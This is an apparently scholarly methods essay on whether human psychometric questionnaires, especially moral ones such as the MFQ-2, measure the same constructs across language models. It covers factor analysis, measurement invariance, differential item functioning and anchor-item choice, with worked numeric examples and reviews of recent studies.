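The reply by Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), *Against the Mainstream*, offers a mathematical proof that differences in group means cause non-invariance on closed scales, and maintains that the usual tests are therefore inconclusive. The argument is convincing for linear models of groups near the end of a scale, but it shows only that this test can't establish whether the items are comparable. Even a better model has little variation to analyze when a ceiling effect makes almost every answer the same.

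Fischer and colleagues (2023) take a middle position in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. They agree that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but they use simulations and survey data to argue that a biased score can still have the expected correlations. For example, if people in richer countries were more likely to choose high numbers, a scale would correlate with wealth even if the construct did not.

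Both sides can be right about different claims. Suppose many countries' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and faulty items add unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.2. A true correlation of 0.70 with some outcome would fall only to 0.70 × √(0.25/0.29) ≈ 0.65, so the link to that outcome would still look strong. But the error in the gap between any two countries would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28, so a real difference of 0.3 could easily vanish or double in the measured scores. Strong correlations across many groups therefore lend little support to a claim about two of them, such as a claim that two language models differ.

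The dispute already affects tests of language models. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) based the benchmark in *GYROval* partly on Welzel's index of emancipative values, which covers autonomy, equality, choice and voice. They cite an analysis by Sokolov in which only the part of the index about reproductive and sexual choice was invariant across countries. They have no human answers to their items, so their scores can't be used to compare a model with a country on Welzel's scale, and they limit their claims to how stably the benchmark ranks 20 models.

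## Testing whether a questionnaire has the same structure in different language models

A factor model estimates its loadings from how answers to different items vary together across respondents, so it needs many respondents in every group. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi, et al., 2025) cites a common guideline of ten respondents per item, or about 300 in total. At ten per item, the 36-item MFQ-2 would need 360 respondents per group. If the groups are two language models, each group has only one member, so researchers have to decide what counts as a respondent before they test invariance.

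### Why repeated runs contain no factor structure

The easiest option is to give a model the same questionnaire hundreds of times and treat each run as a person. Suppose that models really do differ on a common factor η, such as concern for authority, and that model *m* answers item *j* on run *r* with

$$x_{mjr} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\,\eta_m + e_{mjr}$$

The level η has no subscript for the run, because the model's tendency stays the same each time. Only the noise *e* changes. If the noise is independent, the covariance between items *j* and *k* is

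$$\text{across runs of one model: } 0, \qquad \text{across models: } \lambda_j\lambda_k\,\text{Var}(\eta)$$

In the invented answers below, model A cares more about authority than model B.

| Run | A, item 1 | A, item 2 | B, item 1 | B, item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Model A answers item 2 with a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time, whether it answered item 1 with a 3 or a 4. The correlation between the items is therefore zero in A, and it is also zero in B. A factor analysis of either model's runs would find no common factor, even though the two models differ by two points on both items.

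Pooling all eight runs gives a correlation of 0.8, but this is no evidence of a common factor either. The correlation comes entirely from the difference between models A and B. Because two points always lie on a straight line, any two items on which the models differ would look strongly related.

Aksoy presented the MFQ-2 items to each model as prompts and repeated the questionnaire 100 times per language. If each item was sent in a separate call, "run 17" only labels a set of answers from unrelated calls. Shuffling the answers to one item among the 100 runs would then change only chance correlations between items.

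Items can also correlate across runs for reasons unrelated to the trait. If a model's most likely answer to two items is 5, it will answer 5 to both almost every time at a low temperature, and will give lower answers to both more often at a high temperature. Mixing temperatures therefore makes the items correlate. Earlier answers in the same conversation can have a similar effect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the items accumulated. If that shift starts earlier in some runs than in others, many answers will vary together across runs.

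### What else could count as a respondent

Researchers have used or could use several substitutes, and each gives "invariance between models A and B" a different meaning.

| Respondent | Source of covariance between items | Meaning of invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | Earlier answers in the conversation, or settings that vary between runs | Runs drift in the same pattern in A and B |
| Prompt variant | Wordings that shift several answers at once | A and B react to the prompts in the same pattern |
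| Assigned persona | The model's associations between a description and various answers | A and B portray differences between people in the same way |
| Fine-tuned version | Further training that changes several answers together | Training moves the items together in the same way in A and B |
| Many models pooled | Differences in how developers built and trained them | Items work alike in two groups of models, such as two companies' |

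A structure found with one kind of respondent may not appear with another. Across people, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but any one person makes more errors when typing faster. Similarly, answers to authority and loyalty items could correlate across models but not across prompts for a single model.

Fine-tuned versions are the most like a group of respondents with different dispositions, because each has its own weights. They are also the most expensive, and none of the factor analyses below uses them. When researchers pool models, they can't test whether the questionnaire has the same structure in two particular models, because each model contributes only one data point.

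### The first factor analyses

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, analysed models' answers to the BFI-2, a 60-item test of the Big Five personality traits. To make the answers vary, the researchers assigned personas or randomly set the first answer in the conversation. No model of human personality acceptably fitted the data from any of the language models. The researchers therefore did not run a multi-group analysis, and left comparisons such as Llama against GPT models to future work.

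In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) ran three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) repeatedly, at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1, and collected 401 responses from each. They compared these with responses from 365 British adults. The questionnaires were the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits with ten items each, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

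GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark traits, the other two models' answers failed the checks for common factors. On the HEXACO-60, the six-factor model produced an improper solution for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with correlations above 1 between factors, and did not converge for GPT-4. An exploratory analysis, which doesn't fix the factors in advance, suggested five factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven for GPT-4. It also suggested seven for the human sample, but in that sample most items grouped as the theory predicts.

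Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't validly measure similar constructs in the models, and that the constructs may not exist there. The first conclusion holds for scores from repeated runs. The second goes further than the data, because models A and B in the example would fail the same checks even though the trait exists and they differ on it. The human benchmark was also weak, with a CFI of only 0.75. Peereboom and colleagues recognise the underlying problem, which is that nobody can validate an instrument on a single individual. They assume that a model resembles a population that one can sample.

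A later study, *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It gave GPT-4 the BFI-2 a hundred times, keeping earlier answers in the conversation. For the item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring these loadings gives the share of variance in answers to this item that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. With a hundred runs, sampling error in a loading is around 0.1, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. But the study had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers never varied, and it recorded refusals as "neutral", which can make items correlate if some runs contain several refusals.

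### Models answering as other people

Personas provide the variation that repeated runs lack. In the largest test, *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used survey answers about work from 263 Lithuanian employees. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, each containing eleven facts such as age, education and managerial role. For each profile, the models answered all 68 items as that person in a single call.

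To compare factor structures they used Tucker's φ, which measures how similar two columns of loadings are:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \lambda'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2 \,\sum_j \lambda_j'^2}}$$

A φ of 1 means the loadings are proportional. But φ can be high even when the patterns of loadings differ. If three items load at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model, the order is reversed, yet φ is 1.45/1.49 ≈ 0.97. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the item labels of each model's loadings 500 times and recalculated φ to see what values chance would produce.

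| Questionnaire | Mean φ | Mean φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest average φ, but ten models scored no better on it than shuffled loadings would. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, had a φ of 0.856, which would seem acceptable without that comparison. Seven models are missing for work performance because their factor solutions were invalid.

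The chance level for work engagement is probably high because one general factor dominates the human data for that questionnaire, as it does for all but the work performance questionnaire. When every item has a similar positive loading, shuffling the labels makes little difference. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance level to the questionnaire's 17 items and three factors. That can't be the main reason, because the work performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors, and its chance level is less than half as high. Moral questionnaires whose foundations correlate strongly would also have high chance levels, so a high φ for them would mean little without a chance level to compare it with.

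The personas' answers also varied less across items than people's did, with an average standard deviation per respondent of 0.79 compared with 1.19. The models separated related subscales less well. On a standard measure that compares correlations between subscales with correlations within them, 67% of subscale pairs were too similar to count as distinct, versus 33% in the human data.

Such uniformity can make a questionnaire look more reliable. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how well a scale's items agree, is

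$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

for *k* standardised items with an average correlation of *r̄*. Six items that correlate at 0.3 have an alpha of 0.72. If a model answers them all in line with one overall impression of the persona and the correlation rises to 0.6, alpha rises to 0.90, although the answers now contain less information about what distinguishes the items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn about this inflation, but their own alphas hardly show it. On the 18-item scale of attitudes to change, the human value was already 0.92, and the models' values differed from it by at most 0.08. The overlap between subscales is better evidence.

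It is unclear whether the uniformity comes from the personas or from answering the whole questionnaire in one call. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split the questionnaire into twelve calls for five models, subscale scores shifted by up to 1.26 standard deviations, with the largest shift in Llama 4 Maverick. They calculated the factor statistics only for the single-call responses. They also planned to test whether requiring equal loadings would worsen the fit, but dropped the test because the confirmatory models did not converge reliably.

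### Simulated men and women

Cipriani and colleagues managed to run multi-group factor analyses with one model, GPT-4o-mini. They prompted it to impersonate a British person of a given age, gender and, usually, ethnicity, and averaged its answers over three wordings of the prompt. Each of the four studies had about 300 simulated respondents and a similar number of real ones.

One study used a 25-item scale of how competent people feel with digital technology. When the researchers compared simulated men with simulated women, CFI was 0.954 when only the structure had to match, 0.953 with equal loadings and 0.932 with equal intercepts. The scale passed the test of equal loadings, but the drop of 0.021 for equal intercepts is about twice the usual limit. On a scale about noticing climate change, even the basic structure fitted poorly (CFI 0.827), and requiring equal intercepts reduced CFI to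 0.640. Two new scales, about shame and anxiety over AI, passed every step. The abstract's claim of full invariance across gender therefore holds for only half the studies.

The simulated men and women came from the same model and differed systematically only in what the prompt said about them. Unequal intercepts mean that changing the gender in the prompt shifted some answers by more or less than the general shift in digital confidence would predict, which could reflect a stereotype about particular digital skills. This is evidence of how the model portrays men and women, but not of whether the questionnaire works the same way in two models.

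Comparisons of simulated and real respondents also had mixed results. The new scales met the criterion for equal intercepts or missed it very narrowly, but the digital scale failed at equal loadings and the climate scale failed at the first step. Cipriani and colleagues had selected items for the new scales based on simulated answers, which may have favoured items that GPT-4o-mini answers in an orderly way.

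A good factor structure also didn't mean that the simulated answers matched the right people. On the digital scale, the researchers paired each simulated respondent with a real one of the same age and gender. Simulated confidence in creating content correlated at 0.24 with the real person's confidence in the same skill, but at 0.34 with their confidence in solving problems. The simulated scores seem to follow something general, such as age, rather than the specific skill. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it is a category error to treat the noise in repeated draws from one model as individual differences. Adding demographic details to the prompt only partly answers this objection.

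*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to testing several models. A digital twin is a model that receives data about a real person and answers on that person's behalf. The study compared twins with people on the Big Five Inventory, separately for four models, using networks of correlated items instead of factors. With demographic data alone, the items formed the same groups as in people for Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. To get the same groups, the researchers had to remove an openness item for DeepSeek V4-Flash and several items, including four reverse-worded agreeableness items, for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When the twins received data from experiments on reasoning biases, the items no longer formed the same groups as in people for Qwen.

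If two models each had the same loadings as people, they would have the same loadings as each other, so comparing each model with a human sample can indirectly test whether the models' loadings match. But these comparisons share the limits of all persona studies. Two models could portray a conservative and a liberal in the same way, and a loyalty item could still measure something different in each model when it answers without a persona.

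### Fifty models as one population

Pooling models avoids the use of personas. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on subjects including values, personality, emotion and well-being. They sent each item in a separate request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They then reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for the directions along which the models differed most.

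The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the 45 scores, and the second accounted for 12.0%. If the scores had been unrelated, the largest component would have accounted for about 8%. Thirty-two of the 45 scores had a correlation with the first component above 0.5 or below −0.5. Models from the same company could be far apart on it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, a gap of nearly two thirds of the full range (−10.34 to 8.05).

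The figure of 47.1% may overstate how much ordinary questionnaire scores have in common. Plisiecki and colleagues scored each questionnaire by its first factor or component, the direction along which the models differ most, rather than by the rules in its manual. This method favours any response tendency that runs through all the questionnaires. Some of the factors also rest on very few models, because the analysis could only use models that gave a valid answer to every item.

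To find out what the component measures, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 289 of the items without seeing the models' answers. Models at the high end agreed more with items that describe an inner life and less with socially desirable ones. The students' six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation between items. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, disagreement between models fell most on items about topics like mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. The researchers interpret the component partly as a readiness to claim experiences, and they stress that claiming an experience doesn't establish that a model has it.

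Such a tendency could easily distort a moral score. Suppose a care scale has three items about feeling distress at others' suffering and three about the duty to help. One model rates all six at 4.5. Another gives the duty items the same rating but denies having feelings, so it rates the distress items at 2. Its average is 3.25, and the gap of 1.25 looks like a difference in concern for others. This is a failure of invariance in which the intercepts of the three distress items differ between the models.

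Other evidence from pooled models suggests that models tend to give similar answers whichever way an item is worded. Didenko and colleagues report a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. People's average answers to ordinary and reverse-worded items had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82, and a negative correlation is expected before the reverse-worded answers are recoded. The models' correlations were positive, at 0.61 to 0.81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variance in models' answers to response bias, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

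Those percentages don't seem to add evidence beyond the correlations. If an ordinary score is trait plus bias, a reversed score is bias minus trait, and there is no noise, the share due to bias is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 0.61 gives 81% and −0.82 gives 9%, which match the published figures. The correlations still mean that a researcher who pools models and finds a strong factor must first check whether it is only a shared response bias.

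Models that scored high on the component Plisiecki and colleagues found agreed more with some items, such as those about emotional overwhelm, and less with others, such as those about loneliness, so the component is not simply a habit of agreeing. Neither study tested whether items work the same way in different groups of models.

### Sorting statements instead of rating them

In Q methodology, each respondent sorts the same set of statements into columns from lowest to highest priority. The researcher then correlates respondents across statements, whereas the usual factor analysis correlates statements across respondents. With 140 statements, a correlation needs only two respondents and is based on 140 pairs of placements. A single model can therefore be a respondent itself, without a substitute.

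*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 140 moral statements, with 35 people and 12 models. Each statement goes into one of nine columns, scored from −4 to 4, and each column holds a fixed number of statements, from 8 at either end to 28 in the middle. People sorted the statements into columns directly, while models ranked all 140 and a program assigned the ranks to columns.

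The fixed columns remove some response habits. Nobody can agree with everything or avoid the ends of the scale, because every sort has an average of 0 and a sum of squares of 640. The correlation between two sorts is therefore

$$r = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{1280}$$

where *dᵢ* is the distance in columns between the two placements of statement *i*. If two models place half the statements two columns apart and agree on the rest, the sum is 70 × 4 = 280 and the correlation is 0.78. The price is that a sort contains no information about overall level. A model that considers all 140 principles vital and one that considers them all trivial can produce the same sort.

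The human sorts yielded three factors, each a typical ranking that several people shared. Zheng and colleagues named them Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. To compare the models with these factors, they ran a principal component analysis on ten repeated sorts from each model. The resulting components describe a model's run-to-run noise, whereas the human factors describe differences between people. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each produced ten identical sorts, so there was no structure to compute. Among the other models, the highest similarity to the human factors was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. A low value could mean that a model has different moral priorities, or only that there is no reason to expect run-to-run noise to resemble disagreement between people.

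Comparing each model's average sort with the three human rankings avoids this problem. Most models correlated only weakly with even their closest human ranking, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. These figures also depend on the prompt. For GPT-5.1, single sorts under one prompt correlated at about 0.48. If wording made no difference, averages of three sorts should correlate at 3 × 0.48/(1 + 2 × 0.48) ≈ 0.73. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, the averages correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

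Sorting 140 statements in one reply is demanding, and a model that copied their printed order every time would look perfectly stable. Researchers should shuffle the statements between runs and average over several wordings before they compare models. They could then run the ordinary Q analysis with each model's average sort as one respondent, to find which models share a ranking. Even a clear result would not establish invariance, because two models can interpret the same statement differently and therefore rank it differently.

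### Should researchers stop using human questionnaires?

In a 2026 position paper subtitled "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests", Sühr, Dorner and colleagues compare such tests to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number although the robot has no pulse. They argue that the loadings come from a human population and may not hold for models, and that the construct may have no counterpart in a model.

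They also warn that human-like averages are weak evidence of a human-like trait. On a five-point scale, average human scores for the Big Five lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that gives the same answer to every item lands near the midpoint once researchers recode the reverse-worded items, so its profile looks human. Researchers also cannot assume invariance between two language models, because developers train them on different data.

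The simplest of several defenses for still using moral questionnaires is to make no claim about a trait. The statement "Model A rates these sixteen acts less severely than model B" describes answers to sixteen questions, so it requires good sampling of prompts but no latent variable. Sühr and colleagues accept a similar use of benchmarks for ranking models. This defense no longer works if the researcher calls the result a difference in loyalty, because loyalty is a trait.

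The failed factor analyses mostly concern runs or personas, so they can't rule out a common factor that distinguishes models from one another. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. This limitation removes evidence against the questionnaires but doesn't provide evidence for them. The pooled studies, which do compare models, give little support to the intended traits.

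Many questionnaires also fail tests of invariance among people, but that doesn't justify trusting the scores of models. It means that comparisons between people need more care too. A stronger defence of using models' scores would be separate evidence that they predict what the models do elsewhere.

Sühr and colleagues propose building tests specifically for AI, but they acknowledge that nobody has defined the population of models from which to draw a sample. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few base models, and new ones appear quickly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that models' self-reports can differ from their behaviour even on an instrument designed for them.

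### The test that is missing

No one seems to have published a multi-group invariance test of a moral questionnaire across language models. Such a test is possible, but the researcher would have to create the respondents.

One could fine-tune several hundred versions of each of two open-weight models on varied texts, using the same texts and training procedure for both models. Each version would count as one respondent, and the two base models would be the groups. The texts should differ in the moral views they express, since versions that differ only in style would not vary in the construct. As a check, versions trained on texts that favour obedience should score higher on authority items than on unrelated ones.

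Each item should have its own call, so that earlier answers can't create correlations. Averaging each version's answers over prompt variants and repetitions would reduce noise. With the 36 items of the MFQ-2, 360 versions of each of two models, five prompt variants and two repetitions, the study would take 36 × 360 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 259,200 calls, fewer than Huang's study of yes/no bias used. Training the 720 versions would probably cost more than the calls.

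The analysis could then test for equal structure, equal loadings and equal intercepts in the usual order, stopping if the six-factor model fits badly in either group. Adding reversed statements would help detect a general tendency to agree, which equal intercepts can't rule out. Researchers would have to use personas for models they can't fine-tune freely, and the result would then apply only to how those models portray people.

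Even if the questionnaire passes, comparing the two original models requires assuming that items which move together when fine-tuning changes a model also move together between the originals. The original models may differ in ways that none of the fine-tuned versions do. One check is to estimate an original model's level on the factor from each item separately. If five authority items put model A one unit above average and the sixth puts it one unit below, the six answers should not be combined into one authority score, even if the questionnaire as a whole has passed.

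## Finding single items that work differently in different models

A questionnaire can fail an invariance test because of one or two items, so researchers also examine items one at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if respondents from different groups answer it differently despite having the same level of the latent variable. *Child development with the D-score*, a guide to measuring development in young children, gives the example of climbing stairs. Of two equally developed children, the one from a culture where stairs are common has had more practice and is more likely to succeed.

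### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

For yes/no answers, researchers often use the two-parameter logistic model from item response theory, which describes how the probability of each answer depends on the latent variable. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, add a term for DIF. For respondent *i* and item *j*,

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(Y_{ij}=1) = a_j\theta_i + d_j + \gamma_j x_i$$

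θ is the respondent's level of the latent variable, and *d* is how easy the item is to endorse. The discrimination *a* measures how strongly the answer depends on θ, like a loading in a factor model. The group indicator *x* is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, so γ is the item's DIF. If *a* is 1, *d* is 0 and γ is 1.5, respondents with θ = 0 endorse the item with a probability of 50% in the first group and 82% in the second.

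This DIF is uniform because it shifts the log-odds equally at every level of θ. Non-uniform DIF varies with θ. Suppose γ is 0, but the discrimination is 1 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. At θ = 2 the probabilities of endorsing the item are 88% and 95%, while at θ = −2 they are 12% and 5%. The second group endorses the item more at high levels and less at low levels, so subtracting a constant cannot correct the difference.

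A common test for both kinds is a logistic regression of the answers to one item:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(Y=1) = b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 x + b_3 s x$$

The predictor *s* is an estimate of the respondent's level, such as the score on the other items. If *b₂* differs from zero and *b₃* does not, the DIF is uniform. If *b₃* differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform.

The regression needs respondents at different levels within each group. Repeated calls to two language models don't provide this variation, so the predictors *s* and *x* carry the same information and the regression can't separate their effects. A researcher with two models can only compare the gap between them on one item with the gaps on the others, which can't reveal non-uniform DIF. The regression would work with dozens of models in each group.

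### When an uneven gap is not DIF

Interpreting a model × item interaction as differential item functioning (DIF) requires a claim about how far apart the models are on the latent variable, and therefore how large the gap on each item should be.

Items that differ in discrimination produce an interaction without any DIF. If model B is one unit above model A, the gap is 0.5 logits on an item with a discrimination of 0.5 and 2 logits on an item with a discrimination of 2. A difference in decisiveness between models has a similar effect. If A's log-odds on three items are 1, 0 and −1, and B's are 2, 0 and −2, the gaps are 1, 0 and −1. Running the same model at half the temperature would produce this pattern without changing its moral views.

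Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, including the MFQ-30 and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, five times each in Chinese and English. Scores for purity, loyalty and authority tended to be higher in Chinese, and scores for fairness lower. They also compared the two languages item by item, but they do not interpret the differences as conventional differential item functioning (DIF) because they did not adjust for an underlying trait.

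That adjustment could reverse the conclusion about an item. If scores on all six authority items rose by half a point in Chinese, each item would show a language effect, but none would stand out from the others. If scores on five rose by half a point and the sixth stayed the same, the sixth would be the main candidate for DIF, even though it would be the only item without a language effect.

### Why the answers cannot identify the sound items

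To estimate DIF, researchers put the groups on a common scale using anchor items, which they assume work the same way in all groups. In the invented example below, two models answer five authority items, all with a discrimination of 1. The first columns give the log-odds of endorsing each item, and the last three give the DIF under different assumptions about the anchors.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Gap | DIF, items 1–4 as anchors | DIF, item 5 as anchor | DIF, average gap as anchor |
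|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B's lead on the latent variable | | | | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

If the first four items are the anchors, B is 0.5 higher in concern for authority and item 5 has a DIF of 1.5. If item 5 is the anchor instead, B's lead is 2.0 and the other four items are biased against B. Averaging the five gaps without anchors gives a lead of 0.8.

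All three solutions reproduce the ten log-odds exactly. Chen and colleagues give the general rule. If β is the difference between the groups on the latent variable, then for any constant *c*, these replacements leave every probability unchanged:

$$\beta \to \beta + c, \qquad \gamma_j \to \gamma_j - a_j c$$

Setting *c* to 1.5 turns the first solution into the one with item 5 as the anchor. A million more calls would make the log-odds more precise, but would not help us choose among the three solutions.

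All five gaps are positive, so we can still conclude that B is higher as long as at least one item is sound. If the gap on item 5 were −1.0, even the direction of the difference would depend on the choice of anchors.

### Choosing and defending anchors

Most methods for choosing anchors assume that the majority of items are free of DIF. Chen and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest total absolute DIF. The total is 1.5 with the first four items as anchors, 2.4 with the average gap and 6.0 with item 5, so their method gives a lead of 0.5. When all discriminations are equal, this amounts to taking the median gap, and it gives the right answer if more than half of the items are free of DIF.

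Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, use the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to find the solution in which a few items have most of the DIF. In the example, the index is 0.8 for a lead of 0.5, 0.3 for a lead of 0.8 and 0.2 for a lead of 2.0. A plot of the index against all possible leads has a second, lower peak at 2.0, where item 5 is free of DIF. Strobl and colleagues recommend looking at such peaks because they can reveal a cluster of items that measure something else.

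Using the average gap is simpler, but it assumes that DIF in one direction cancels DIF in the other. In the example, this assumption gives four sound items a DIF of −0.3 each, and with enough calls all four would be statistically significant. Another common method removes the items that show DIF and tests again with the rest as anchors. As Chen and colleagues point out, the resulting p-values are unreliable because the same data are used to choose the anchors and test the items.

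Strobl and colleagues stress that researchers in a real study can't check from the answers whether they chose the right anchors. The assumption that most items work the same way in both models is also doubtful for some moral questionnaires. Kirgis suspected that many loyalty scenes set loyalty against honesty. Suppose 12 of 16 do, and two models differ only in how much they value honesty. Those 12 scenes would show a similar gap between the models, so a method that relies on this assumption would use them as anchors and flag the other four, which measure loyalty best.

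*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) shows how common DIF can be, although its tests did not involve moral judgments. About 100 language models answered translated versions of MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a knowledge test. The groups compared were languages, and the anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. Among the remaining items, an average of 48.3% in MGSM and 31.8% in MMLU were significantly harder or easier than in English, after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty.

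In Swahili, the share for MMLU was 69%. Even if all the anchors were sound, that would be about 52% of all items, so a method that assumes most items are sound could fail. Dhar and colleagues avoid that assumption, but they used the same answers to choose their anchors and to test the other items. They tested only difficulty because the items' discriminations varied too much between languages to provide anchors, so the extent of non-uniform DIF is unknown.

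Researchers can best defend their choice of anchors with a reason that doesn't depend on the models' answers. Before collecting data, they could ask raters how far each loyalty scene also involves honesty, harm or fairness, and use as anchors only the scenes that involve little besides loyalty. They should then report the gap between the models under every plausible set of anchors. If the gap ranges from 0.5 to 2.0, as in the example, readers need that range as much as the preferred estimate.

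### Greater severity or a different order

When several models judge the same scenarios, researchers can treat the models as raters, like examiners marking the same essays. The many-facet Rasch model does this by giving each scenario and each model a position on one scale. Let *P* be the probability that model *m* gives scenario *n* a certain rating for wrongness. Then

$$\ln\frac{P_{nmk}}{P_{nm(k-1)}} = \theta_n + \alpha_m - \tau_k$$

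where θ is the wrongness of the scenario, α is the severity of the model, and τ is the threshold between ratings *k* − 1 and *k*. If the models answer several questions about each scenario, the formula also includes a term for each question's difficulty. All discriminations are equal, so a severe model differs from a mild one by the same amount on every scenario.

In this invented example, three models judge three scenarios, and the numbers are the values of θ + α.

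| Scenario | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Model B is more severe than A by 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 from its values makes them identical to A's. Model C is as severe as A on average, but it rates scenario 3 as worse than scenario 2, whereas A rates scenario 2 as worse. No adjustment for severity can reconcile A and C, because no single value for the wrongness of scenario 2 fits both. Models can therefore share a common scale if they differ only in severity, but not if they order the scenarios differently. A model that kept A's order but doubled the distances between scenarios would also violate the formula.

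Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied this model to ratings of hate speech, a related task but not a moral questionnaire. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insults, dehumanises or calls for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the positions of comments and questions at values from earlier human ratings. On this scale, all nine models were more likely than the median person to rate a comment as hateful.

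Sachdeva and Boudol then let each model's readiness vary between questions, and 30 of the 90 interaction terms were significant. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers would predict, and most showed less readiness than predicted on questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. After reading the largest disagreements, they suggest that the models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do but apply the general label more broadly.

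These terms also depend on the choice of anchor. If a model's general readiness is its average over the ten questions, a strong pull towards "yes" on one question makes the model look slightly too reluctant on the other nine. This could explain part of the apparent reluctance about violence. The same problem affects the scale that Sachdeva and Boudol estimated from the language models alone, because they linked it to the human scale through a single question about sentiment. A different linking question would shift all the questions by the same amount, so the distances between them would not change. The questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale than on the human scale.

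### An audit of severity in essay marking

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured severity and ordering together, again outside morality. Twelve language models marked 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. The mildest model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. All 12 models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal this spread.

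Severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, and the model × essay interaction for 14.3%. The interaction has a standard deviation of about 59 points, so after correcting for severity, the gap between two models on a single essay would still have a standard deviation of √2 × 59 ≈ 83 points. Sunkavalli tested this correction by estimating each model's average deviation from human scores on 100 essays and subtracting it. The typical error on other essays fell only from 191 to 160 points. The remaining error includes differences in how essays are ranked, noise, and errors in the human scores.

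Severity also sometimes varied with essay quality. Compared with human markers, every model was harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of four sets of English essays. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth. This resembles non-uniform DIF, because the size of the bias depends on the essay's quality. A moral equivalent would be a model that rates minor wrongs more severely than people do and grave wrongs less severely.

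Severity also changed between model versions. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. All five version changes in the study produced shifts larger than chance would explain, though some of the change may come from the hosting platform. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time.

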